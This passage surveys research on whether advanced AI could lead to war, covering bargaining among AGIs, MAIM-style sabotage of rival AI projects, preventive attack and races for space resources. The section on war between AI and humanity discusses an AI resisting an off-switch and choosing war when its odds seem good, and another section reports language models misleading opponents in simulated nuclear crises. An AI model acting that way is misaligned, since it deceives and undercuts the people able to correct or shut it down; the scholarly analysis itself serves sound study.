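Which problem is worse depends on what rivals believe about the outcome. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* concludes that commitment problems are the greater danger between states racing to superintelligence, because a state that expects to fall behind may prefer to attack first. This conclusion is less convincing if Fearon is right that superintelligence couldn't overcome nuclear deterrence, because the leader could never be almost certain of winning without unacceptable losses, and a nuclear war would destroy so much that both sides would accept a wide range of deals to avoid it.

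### Why AGIs might still fight each other

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines which causes of war would remain among AGIs that always chose whatever they expected to serve their goals best. It counts a conflict as costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. Such conflicts could still result from private information, commitment problems or miscoordination, where each AGI makes a reasonable choice without knowing what the other will do.

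Suppose two AGIs compete for a prize worth 100, and each irrevocably commits itself to demanding either 40 or 60 before it learns what the other has chosen. If they choose differently, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 40, they share the prize equally. If both demand 60, they fight, and each expects to get 20. Demanding 60 is the better choice for an AGI that thinks there is less than a one in three chance that the other will do the same. If both AGIs think this, they fight. A greater ability to make binding commitments doesn't solve the problem, because both AGIs have already bound themselves to demands that conflict.

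Some AGIs might not consider conflict bad for them. An AGI driven by pure spite would want its rival to do as badly as possible, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept a settlement it disliked. Clifton and colleagues thought such extreme preferences were unlikely, but milder versions also make bargaining harder.

In the first example, A has a 60% chance of winning a prize of 100. If A and B are spiteful, and each values a loss of 2 to the other as much as a gain of 1 to themselves, the bargaining range for A's share shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. If each values a loss to the other as much as an equal gain to themselves, only a division of exactly 60 to 40 is as good as war for both, and any greater spite rules out a deal.

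Training could produce spiteful AI by accident. If developers keep the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can succeed by harming an opponent more than it harms itself. Developers could look for training methods that don't reward this behaviour. An AI might also misunderstand what people want and adopt an aggressive attitude that its owners would reject after careful thought.

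### War between AI and humanity

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies the bargaining model to AGIs whose goals conflict with people's and whose power is comparable to humanity's. The model is of little use for AI vastly stronger than people, because such an AI would lose almost nothing by going to war. The model doesn't require all AIs to unite under one government. A swarm of copies or a large corporation run by AIs could start a war, and AIs with few rights within a human state might start a civil war.

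People and AIs would find it unusually hard to agree on who would win a war. Test scores don't show how well an AI would fight, and there would be no earlier wars between AI and humanity to learn from. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Goldstein worried in particular about people who assumed that AI could only be an obedient tool and so put their own chance of victory at 100%. If the prize were worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, such people would insist on at least 90. An AI that thought it had more than a 20% chance of winning would rather fight than accept the remaining 10.

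Power would also shift in AI's favour as developers trained larger systems and as AI improved itself. Goldstein pointed out that some of the most important bargains would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that let people install an off-switch would be much weaker in every later dispute, and people who let an AI improve itself would be weaker too. Even a limited right to self-improvement would shift power, though by less.

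If war broke out, the two sides might also find it harder to limit than human armies do. Goldstein gave an example with these payoffs for AI and then humanity:

| | Humanity fights a limited war | Humanity fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **AI fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Restraint is a trust dilemma, in which each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human armies often coordinate on obvious limits, such as stopping at a river, not using nuclear weapons or sparing civilians. These are focal points, choices that each side expects the other to make because they stand out. Humans and AIs might find such limits harder to agree on. AIs might have no civilians for people to spare in return for sparing human ones, their data centres might be inside human cities, and biological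 weapons wouldn't harm them.

Goldstein proposed measuring AI's capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow. Other proposals would give AI more to lose from a war, for example through trade, property rights, a place in democratic institutions or a territory of its own, perhaps in Antarctica. Some of these proposals could cause the conflict they are meant to prevent. An AI would have reason to resist permanent limits on its growth, so people would have to impose them while still strong enough to do so. A territory would give AI resources it could use in a war.

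*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also describes a situation where people and an AGI can either live in peace or attack each other out of fear. The AGI has more reason to attack if it expects people to shut it down, and people have more reason to shut it down if they expect an attack. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would go to war over such a simple coordination problem, because they could talk to each other. Talking would help less if people couldn't tell whether the AGI meant what it said.

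### Would smarter agents avoid the waste?

More intelligent agents should make fewer of the mistakes that lead to war. Fearon knew of no clear case in which an opponent's firmness in a crisis had led leaders to lower their estimate of their own chance of winning. Rational leaders would do this if secrets about military strength were often important, since firmness could be a sign of hidden strength. The lack of clear cases suggests that faulty reasoning may cause some of the disagreements that lead to war. AI could give leaders better estimates, and *Triple Risk* also suggests that it could help them monitor arms-control agreements.

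But better estimates don't help in the example of shifting power, where both sides already understand the situation perfectly. Powell thought better information didn't help Britain avoid war in 1939 either. British leaders had been unsure of Hitler's aims for years, and they became more willing to fight as they learned what he wanted. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler's demand for land in the east.

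Intelligent agents may also be better at bluffing. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises played by versions of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The models reasoned explicitly about commitments in 62% to 85% of games, depending on the model. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. The games had no real victims, so they are weak evidence about what an AI would do in an actual crisis, but they do show that a model can understand why credibility matters and still mislead its opponent.

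The best reason to expect peace is that AI systems might develop better ways to reveal their intentions and bind themselves to agreements. Clifton and colleagues gave several reasons why these methods might not be ready in time or work well enough. An AGI might be able to start a destructive war before it could inspect a rival's reasoning or design a successor that would keep a treaty. It might also fall behind if it spent time making itself easier to inspect. Even much later, a complex civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that a rival could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations.

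Partial progress toward credible commitments could even make conflict worse, because an AGI whose threats are more credible might make more of them. More intelligence therefore makes peace more likely mainly if agents become able to keep promises before power starts to shift quickly.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out in a given case is partly a matter of chance. Even someone who understands these causes well may therefore be unable to predict whether a particular dispute will end in war. A few peaceful settlements between powerful AI systems would be weak evidence that the next dispute would end peacefully.

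## Would a power that is falling behind attack its rival?

A state that expects its rival to grow much stronger may do better by fighting now, even when both sides would gain from a lasting peace. Such an attack is called preventive because it aims to stop the rival from becoming stronger, whereas a state makes a pre-emptive attack because it thinks its rival is about to strike. In a race to superintelligence, the most likely target would be the rival's AI project, including its data centres and the power and chip supplies they depend on.

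### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would let only its firm allies have atomic weapons and would destroy the capacity of any other country that started to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. *Life* magazine later quoted the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

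The United States didn't attack partly because it probably couldn't have won quickly. It had about 9 atomic bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a military review known as the Harmon report examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities with atomic weapons. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself bring surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

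American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. Preventive war also met moral objections. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, rejected it partly because many Americans would find it repugnant, and President Truman called it a weapon of dictators.

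Some of these obstacles would be smaller in a race to superintelligence. An attacker could disable a data centre without killing millions of people. The winner of the race might also gain permanent dominance, whereas the United States could expect to survive alongside a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. But retaliation would be a greater danger than it was in 1948, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then and both the United States and China have them now.

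The precedent also concerns a leader that considered attacking a follower. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes sense if AGI brings military power quickly, because its owner would have better weapons and would know first-hand what AGI could do. A follower trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a strong rival based on a forecast.

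### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that followers would attack if the leader came close enough to superintelligence. They reasoned that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state's survival even if it fails, because the rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI may endanger everyone if it doesn't. They concluded that other states would disable the project before it was finished, and that a state that knew this wouldn't make an open bid for dominance.

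They called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before its owner can use it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They added that MAIM doesn't require a state to know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing the project can deter the state either way.

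MAIM is both a prediction that states will threaten one another's projects, whether or not anyone endorses the idea, and a recommendation for making those threats less likely to start a war. Under the recommendation, states would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, begin with small acts of sabotage and escalate only if the rival ignored them. They would avoid fortifying their own data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout, and would eventually allow inspections.

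For the threat to work, a state must be able to see what its rival is doing, and both must understand what would provoke an attack. The attack must also be able to stop the rival's project without starting a wider war. Critics have found problems with each requirement.

### Seeing the project and drawing a line

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a rival may not think any one of them is worth a war, even if the series ends in superintelligence.

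Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed a red line at what they called an intelligence recursion, in which a large number of AI systems do AI research without people. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger of losing control of AI, objected in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about as late as anyone could draw the line. Systems that write ordinary software could switch to AI research with little warning, and a rival might then have only days or weeks to respond. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after its initial training. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all of this from a distance.

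Hendrycks and Khoja replied that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence. Ord's argument that each round of improvement takes some minimum time supports this. Hendrycks and Khoja also denied that deterrence requires a precise red line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. If talks failed to make the red line clear, a small act of sabotage could serve as a warning.

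Vague lines work better when both sides can see who is near them. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could estimate only roughly how much AI was speeding up research there. A spy would usually know less. A government could therefore attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence, or wait too long because the signs looked like ordinary progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) similarly argues that nations would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the MAIM proposal assumes.

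Inspections would help, but Abecassis thought using MAIM to obtain them was circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, and it would need inspections to see them. It might have to threaten something unrelated to the suspected project, which would look more like blackmail than defence. MIRI's essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or at large concentrations of computing power. Those are easier to monitor, but limiting them would also delay many of AI's benefits.

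Delaney pointed out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the speed of progress affects the follower's motive to attack as well as its warning time. If progress is very fast, the follower may not notice until it is too late. If it is slow, the leader may never gain enough of an advantage to be worth attacking. The risk of an attack is greatest in between, when an intelligence explosion lasts months or a few years.

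### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja thought AI projects were easy targets. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links. Protecting all of this would take a lot of time and effort and make a project less competitive.

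The critics expected sabotage to delay a project but not end it. Abecassis noted that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, slowing both but stopping neither. He acknowledged that this was a small sample.

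Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could physically attack the hundreds of AI-related sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He made the same argument earlier with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They also argued that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack.

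Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also objected that a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and is attacked, so it may have little to lose by continuing. Suppose finishing a project would take another 20 units of spending and success would be worth 100 units. Even if sabotage has a 70% chance of stopping the project, continuing is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 units. Sabotage would need more than an 80% chance of stopping the project to deter a state that cares only about the average outcome. Cautious leaders might give up sooner, but leaders who feared a rival would otherwise dominate them might continue at even worse odds.

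The attacker could strengthen its threat by promising to damage more than the project. In the example, an added penalty of 30 would lower the value of continuing from 10 to −20. Abecassis thought that MAIM would probably have to rely on such penalties, perhaps including attacks unrelated to AI. That would make MAIM much more dangerous than a threat confined to the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat of attack can be useful even if the leader continues development. The leader would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, and it might choose a slower and safer method of development to avoid provoking an attack. If it fortified its project and refused all inspections, its rivals would learn that it was probably seeking dominance. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would gain some time, but a weaker argument that it would prevent superintelligence,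 because fortification could eventually succeed.

A follower might also prefer theft to sabotage. A copy of the leader's model would narrow the gap without destroying anything, and Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. But a country with much less computing power could not run as many copies as the leader and might still fall behind.

### Keeping an attack limited

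An attack meant to disable one project could look like the start of a war. The data centres it hits may also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so the victim could suffer much more damage than the attacker intended. Wildeford and Delaney cited the American nuclear policy review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be even more dangerous. China might therefore hesitate to attack even if it expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the United States might doubt a Chinese threat to do so.

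Mazarr argued that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, so both could wait. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first and must constantly watch for signs that it should. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which a false alarm could start a war.

Critics also pointed out that governments currently regard training an AI model as legitimate business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expected this to change as governments came to understand the stakes. They compared it to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and sabotaging its project can be self-defence. They accepted that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could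 cause a war, but argued that the race to superintelligence would create those dangers even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

That reply is partly right, because a power that is falling behind could fear superintelligence without having heard of MAIM. But once both governments adopt preventive sabotage as a policy, they will build the means to carry it out and learn to expect it from each other. Whether the policy makes war less likely depends on whether the warnings and inspections are in place before a false alarm occurs.

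Delaney put rough numbers on the prediction that China would force the United States to slow down. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney described as the chance that this dynamic slows AI by at least six months. But by his own definitions, that delay requires only the first two steps, which have a 42% chance of both happening. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down, so the same figures imply a 17% chance that China's attacks delay American AI without making the United States back down. These numbers are all based on one person's guesses.

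### What would make an attack more or less likely

Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, quotes a later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It lists four things that affect the risk:

- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well an attack would work
- what the attack would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

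A simple calculation shows how the first three combine. Suppose domination by a rival would cost a state 100, and a nuclear war would cost it a further 200. Let *b* be the chance that the rival's project would bring domination if nobody stopped it, and *s* the chance that an attack would stop it. Attacking then makes sense only if the risk of nuclear war is below

100*bs*/200, or *bs*/2.

| Chance of domination without an attack | Chance that an attack works | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
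|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% | 4% |

A follower that doubts the power of superintelligence (the first row) has little reason to risk a nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Mazarr reported that Chinese experts mostly saw AI as a gradual competition in which widespread use matters as much as having the best model. Clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could move a government from the first row to the second within weeks.

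Disbelief in the power of AI is therefore unreliable protection against an attack, and it can also leave governments unprepared for a loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the American government's usual procedures. Import AI pointed out that explaining the power of AI to leaders could make them more willing to attack.

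Even if Fearon is right that superintelligence couldn't disarm a nuclear power, leaders may fear that it could and act on that fear. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stressed that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage warned in the same collection that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces. This fear would be especially dangerous in a crisis, when a government has little time to check its intelligence reports.

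A crisis over Taiwan could provide the occasion for an attack. China claims the island, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Delaney noted that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. China could also slow American AI without attacking the American mainland, by cutting off Taiwan's chip exports. But the chips already in American data centres would keep running, so a blockade would do little to stop an intelligence explosion already under way that needed only better software. A blockade would be more useful early in a race, which could tempt China to act before it was sure that superintelligence was close.

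A country that is weaker in AI might have more reason to attack than China does. China can hope to catch up with the United States or to copy its models. Russia has little prospect of competing in AI, but it has a large nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja thought that such a country might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models.

Spreading a project's computers over many sites would make an attack less likely to work, as in the table's third row. Mazarr recommended dispersing, concealing and defending AI infrastructure, together with a formal American promise not to attack China's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposed deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. *Superintelligence Strategy* instead favours keeping projects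 exposed, so that no state can safely make a bid for dominance.

These recommendations conflict because they are based on different expectations about AI progress. Mazarr expected superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others, so that no single advance would let one state dominate. In that case, a state could tolerate its rival's well-protected data centres. But if a few months of research could bring dominance, that protection would remove the follower's last means of stopping the leader, so the follower might attack while the data centres were still being built. Concealment would increase this risk, because it would also hide evidence that a project was harmless.

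The threat of nuclear retaliation remains the strongest reason to expect restraint. The United States and China have both avoided large-scale war with other nuclear powers, and *Triple Risk* says it is hard to imagine either starting one over something that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis. A leader could reduce the pressure on a follower to attack by making domination seem less likely, but ordinary promises might not bind a state that no longer feared anyone. Delaney suggested that the United States could instruct its AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubted that it would agree to limit itself so severely.

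## How would rivals compete for resources in space?

Nuclear weapons can protect a country's territory, but they give it no claim to the asteroids or the sunlight that misses Earth, and a rival could take both without invading anyone.

### Why competition could move off Earth

Once robots can build more robots, Earth could soon be too small for their industry. If today's energy use doubled every year, within 14 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Heat would become a problem sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that fusion plants producing half as much power as Earth receives from the Sun would warm the planet by tens of degrees. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as Earth intercepts, so an economy that moved into space could double its energy use another 31 times.

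A country or company that reached resources in space first could become far richer than everyone else without making anyone poorer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this with Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia is still powerful largely because of that land.

Nobody knows how quickly industry could spread through space. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely estimated how long such AI would take to build a particular technology. The one exception it found was Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could build, which could double in size within weeks. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg had earlier used a 1980s probe design and a procedure for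 taking planets apart to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Both estimates are calculations of what physics and engineering allow and are not based on results from working machines.

As a more modest first step, several large technology companies plan to put AI data centres in orbit. The main attraction is sunlight, which is stronger and more constant there than on the ground, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies explosive AI progress. According to a Forethought podcast, the plans depend on SpaceX's Starship rocket cutting launch costs to about $100 per kilogram or less.

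Starship could also give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. In another Forethought podcast, from November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed whether the United States could use that lead to keep rivals out of space. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. Parrack expected the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them.

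### A race for the Sun's energy

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a small head start could decide who controls the Solar System. Rivals would compete to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors would power mines and factories that make more collectors, so most of the growth would come at the end. In Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan for taking Mercury apart, machines extract 99% of the material in the last four years.

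In the essay's example, the leader's collectors cover 80 times their original area after four years of this growth. A rival that noticed only then would have to launch about 80 times as much equipment as the leader did. If the leader had invested $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion. Rivals could also lose what they had built, because anyone can shade another party's collectors by placing new ones closer to the Sun. Each side would then move inwards until the heat became too great for its materials.

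The essay suggests that a company could disguise the early stages as asteroid mining, although its author was only about 20% sure that this would work. One reader thought 20% was too high, because the research programme would have to be larger than Apollo and would therefore be hard to hide. Another objected that anyone who had self-replicating industry in space would probably have it on Earth too. Rivals would then be growing as fast as they could, and none would let the others get a year ahead. Growth on Earth might therefore produce a winner before anyone built much in space.

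The essay's author guessed that about 70% of the long-term outcome would depend on competition on Earth, 30% on competition around the Sun and almost none on a race to other stars, since whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives more weight to the race to other stars. It calculates that the Sun produces enough energy in less than a minute to accelerate ten billion 1-kilogram probes, one for each reachable galaxy, to 99% of the speed of light. If launching probes takes so little of the Sun's energy, several groups might do it before any of them could stop the others.

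### Hanson's frontier

Groups moving apart at close to the speed of light would be hard to police. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) used economics and natural selection to predict how such groups would behave. In his model, colonists travel as seeds, which carry the machines and information needed to start a colony. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds.

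Whoever reaches a resource-rich place first keeps it, because no one can enforce property rights over places that nobody has reached yet. Colonists also want different things, and each colony decides for itself when to launch seeds for new colonies, and how fast and how far they fly. If this goes on long enough, the colonists at the leading edge will be those whose way of life lets them advance fastest, whatever the first colonists wanted.

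For example, suppose a colony needs 50 years to grow before it can launch 1,000 seeds at half the speed of light, and one seed in 100 survives a journey of 10 light-years. Ten seeds survive, and the frontier advances 10 light-years every 70 years. A bolder colony sends its seeds 15 light-years instead. If the danger is the same in every light-year, only one seed in 1,000 survives that journey, so each colony has a single successor, but the frontier advances 15 light-years every 80 years. The bolder colonists average 19% of the speed of light and the cautious ones 14%, so the bolder colonists take the best oases.

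The same reasoning applies whenever colonies at the leading edge have more than one successor on average. They could give up some of those successors to fly farther or faster, or to leave sooner, and the colonists who did so would pull ahead. This stops only when each colony has an average of one successor. If *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive, the condition at the leading edge is

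*N* = *A*.

A colony may therefore turn everything it can quickly use into seeds and lose all but one of them. It would also devote a lot of resources to protecting them. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the danger in each light-year raises the survival rate to one in a million, so a million of the tougher seeds would produce as many survivors on average as a trillion ordinary ones.

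Hanson also found that colonists in this race would stay at an oasis until its growth began to slow, because until then they would gain more by building up capital than by leaving. People who followed the same strategy wouldn't leave the Solar System in earnest while its economy was still accelerating. An intelligence explosion might therefore delay the race to the stars until industry around the Sun began to run short of easily obtained resources.

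### What the colonists leave behind

Hanson concluded that vast resources could remain unused behind the frontier. A colony that has to launch its seeds within 50 years has no use for material that takes 10,000 years to extract. Colonists in his model won't accept growth below a minimum rate, and they settle only up to a certain share of the oases. Those who fall behind spend their effort trying to catch up, so few stay to develop what the others passed over.

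Colonists could therefore have already passed through our region of space. Hanson offered this as a possible explanation for why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. But the colonists would have had no reason to clean up after themselves, so astronomers might expect to find their debris, or a shortage of the fastest-growing kinds of oasis.

This kind of race begins only if nobody can control the colonists. Hanson argued in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that while the economy around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped forces to overtake colonists who break the rules. Once its growth slows and enough different colonists are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre arrive too late to matter. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that this whole set of assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants, which makes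 the model worth studying but far from a prediction.

One of those assumptions is that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one trip. Colonists then have to stop often, and each stop gives faster colonists another chance to pull ahead. If seeds could reach most of the galaxy in one or two trips, there would be too few generations for selection to change the colonists much.

### Trading mass for speed

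In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculated the resources long trips would require. He assumed a group had technology advanced enough to convert matter entirely into energy. The group turns a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them.

A moving probe has γ times as much energy as it has at rest, where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), *v* is its speed and *c* is the speed of light. Since the probes end up with all the energy that was in the original mass, γ must equal 1/*f*. Solving for the speed gives

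*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²).

At 0.6*c*, 80% of the mass leaves as probes, and at 0.8*c*, 60% does. All of that mass arrives if something outside the probe slows it down, such as a magnetic sail dragging against the thin gas between stars. A probe that brakes with its own rocket has to carry fuel, so even with an ideal rocket it must weigh at least twice as much as its payload at 0.6*c* and three times as much at 0.8*c*. For such probes, combining Sandberg's two formulas gives 1 − *v*/*c* as the share of the original mass that arrives as payload.

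| Speed | Mass launched as probes | Payload left after braking by rocket | Time to travel 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6*c* | 80% | 40% | 1,667 years |
| 0.8*c* | 60% | 20% | 1,250 years |
| 0.9*c* | 44% | 10% | 1,111 years |
| 0.99*c* | 14% | 1% | 1,010 years |
| 0.999*c* | 4.5% | 0.1% | 1,001 years |

Going from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c* means giving up nine-tenths of the payload to shorten a journey of about a thousand years by nine years. A group with no rivals would rarely think that worthwhile, but a group in a race might, because arriving a year before a rival could win it an entire star system.

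### Why the richer side can win everywhere

Suppose A has 100 units of mass and B has 75. Sending a probe to every star they both want takes 60 units of mass in probes. If both try to reach every star, A's probes travel at 0.8*c* and B's at 0.6*c*, so A gets all of them.

B could instead send 30 units of probes to half of the stars, which would give each probe more energy and let it reach 0.92*c*. If A doesn't find out, B wins those stars. But if A can see B's plan, it can use slightly more than 75 units to beat B to every one of them and the rest to reach almost two-thirds of the other stars at 0.6*c*, leaving B with nothing. Sandberg therefore concluded that the richer side completely pre-empts the poorer one when plans are visible, and that secrecy and unpredictable choices of target would matter a lot. B can still force A to use up far more of its mass than A would like, which gives A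 a reason to offer B a share.

Wealth is less useful once both sides approach the practical speed limit set by collisions with dust and gas. Even a speck of dust hits a fast probe with the energy of a bomb, and the gas between stars acts like a beam of protons. If neither side can go any faster, the poorer one can gamble on probes that will probably fail, hoping that a few arrive first. Both sides can then keep adding probes to improve their odds. Sandberg identified this as one of the few situations in which rational racers might use up almost any amount of resources.

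### When it pays to wait

A group that launches later can still arrive first if its probes are faster. Waiting for a time *d* to improve the speed from *v*₁ to *v*₂ pays off over a distance *L* if

*L*/*v*₁ − *L*/*v*₂ > *d*.

Increasing speed from 80% to 81% of the speed of light saves about eight weeks on a journey of 10 light-years, but more than 1,500 years on a journey of 100,000 light-years. Sandberg calculated that, for a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, a gain of one-billionth of the speed of light is worth waiting a year for.

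Rational groups might therefore wait until their technology had stopped improving. The richer side would win a race that started then, so the poorer side would have a reason to launch early and in secret. If the richer side suspected this, it might launch early too.

A group can also reach a destination sooner by collecting resources on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group heads straight for a destination 200 light-years away at 0.83*c* and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group could travel at only 0.55*c* and would take 361 years. If it first settles nearby systems and uses their resources to launch faster probes, it can arrive in 214 years. To arrive first, it has to gather resources for between 7 and 40 years, because a shorter period doesn't provide enough energy and a longer one gives its rival too great a lead.

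The richer group loses in this example only because it ignores nearby resources, which it could have taken before heading for the distant ones. Early competition would therefore probably centre on the nearest stars, even among groups that mainly cared about the farthest galaxies.

The expansion of the universe makes some of these victories permanent. Distant galaxies are moving away so fast that no probe launched from here could reach them, and more galaxies pass out of reach over time. A group with a large enough head start could settle galaxies that its rivals could never reach.

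### Whether a claim would be safe

Arriving first is valuable only if the winner can keep what it reaches. Sandberg assumed that it could, because a defender able to convert matter into energy could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, and the invader would have used many resources of its own to gain nothing. This deters invaders that want resources, but not those that want to eliminate a rival or spread a faith. The threat is also less believable if the defender would rather let an invader use the resources than have no one use them.

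Hanson likewise assumed that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, but thought colonists might have the resources for long-range weapons that destroyed oases. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that a defender with a Dyson swarm needs a fifth as much energy as its attacker, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. An attacker 100 light-years away sees the defender as it was a century ago and has to wait another century to see whether the attack worked, while the defender can rebuild with materials close at hand.

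The advantage is much less certain just after a first settler arrives. According to the essay, spacecraft will probably be easier to destroy than to protect, and a settler might need about 20 years to build a basic Dyson swarm. A rival that arrived a few years late might therefore fight for the system instead of turning back. If rivals expect such fights, they have to devote mass to weapons and escorts, which the formula for speed leaves out.

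### Would pure expanders crowd out everyone else?

On Hanson's frontier, colonists who spend nothing on comfort, art or happiness have an advantage. Settlers who care about these things can keep up by delaying that spending. They can expand as fast as anyone else until there is nothing left to claim, and only then use their resources to create good lives. If they spent those resources earlier and fell behind, competition could fill the universe with colonists that valued only expansion.

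The instructions to do this would take up very little room. A probe has to carry an AI, star maps and a library of technology anyway, and all that data would be a small part of its mass. If the extra instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would arrive less than four days late after a journey of ten billion light-years, a much smaller delay than ordinary accidents of travel would cause.

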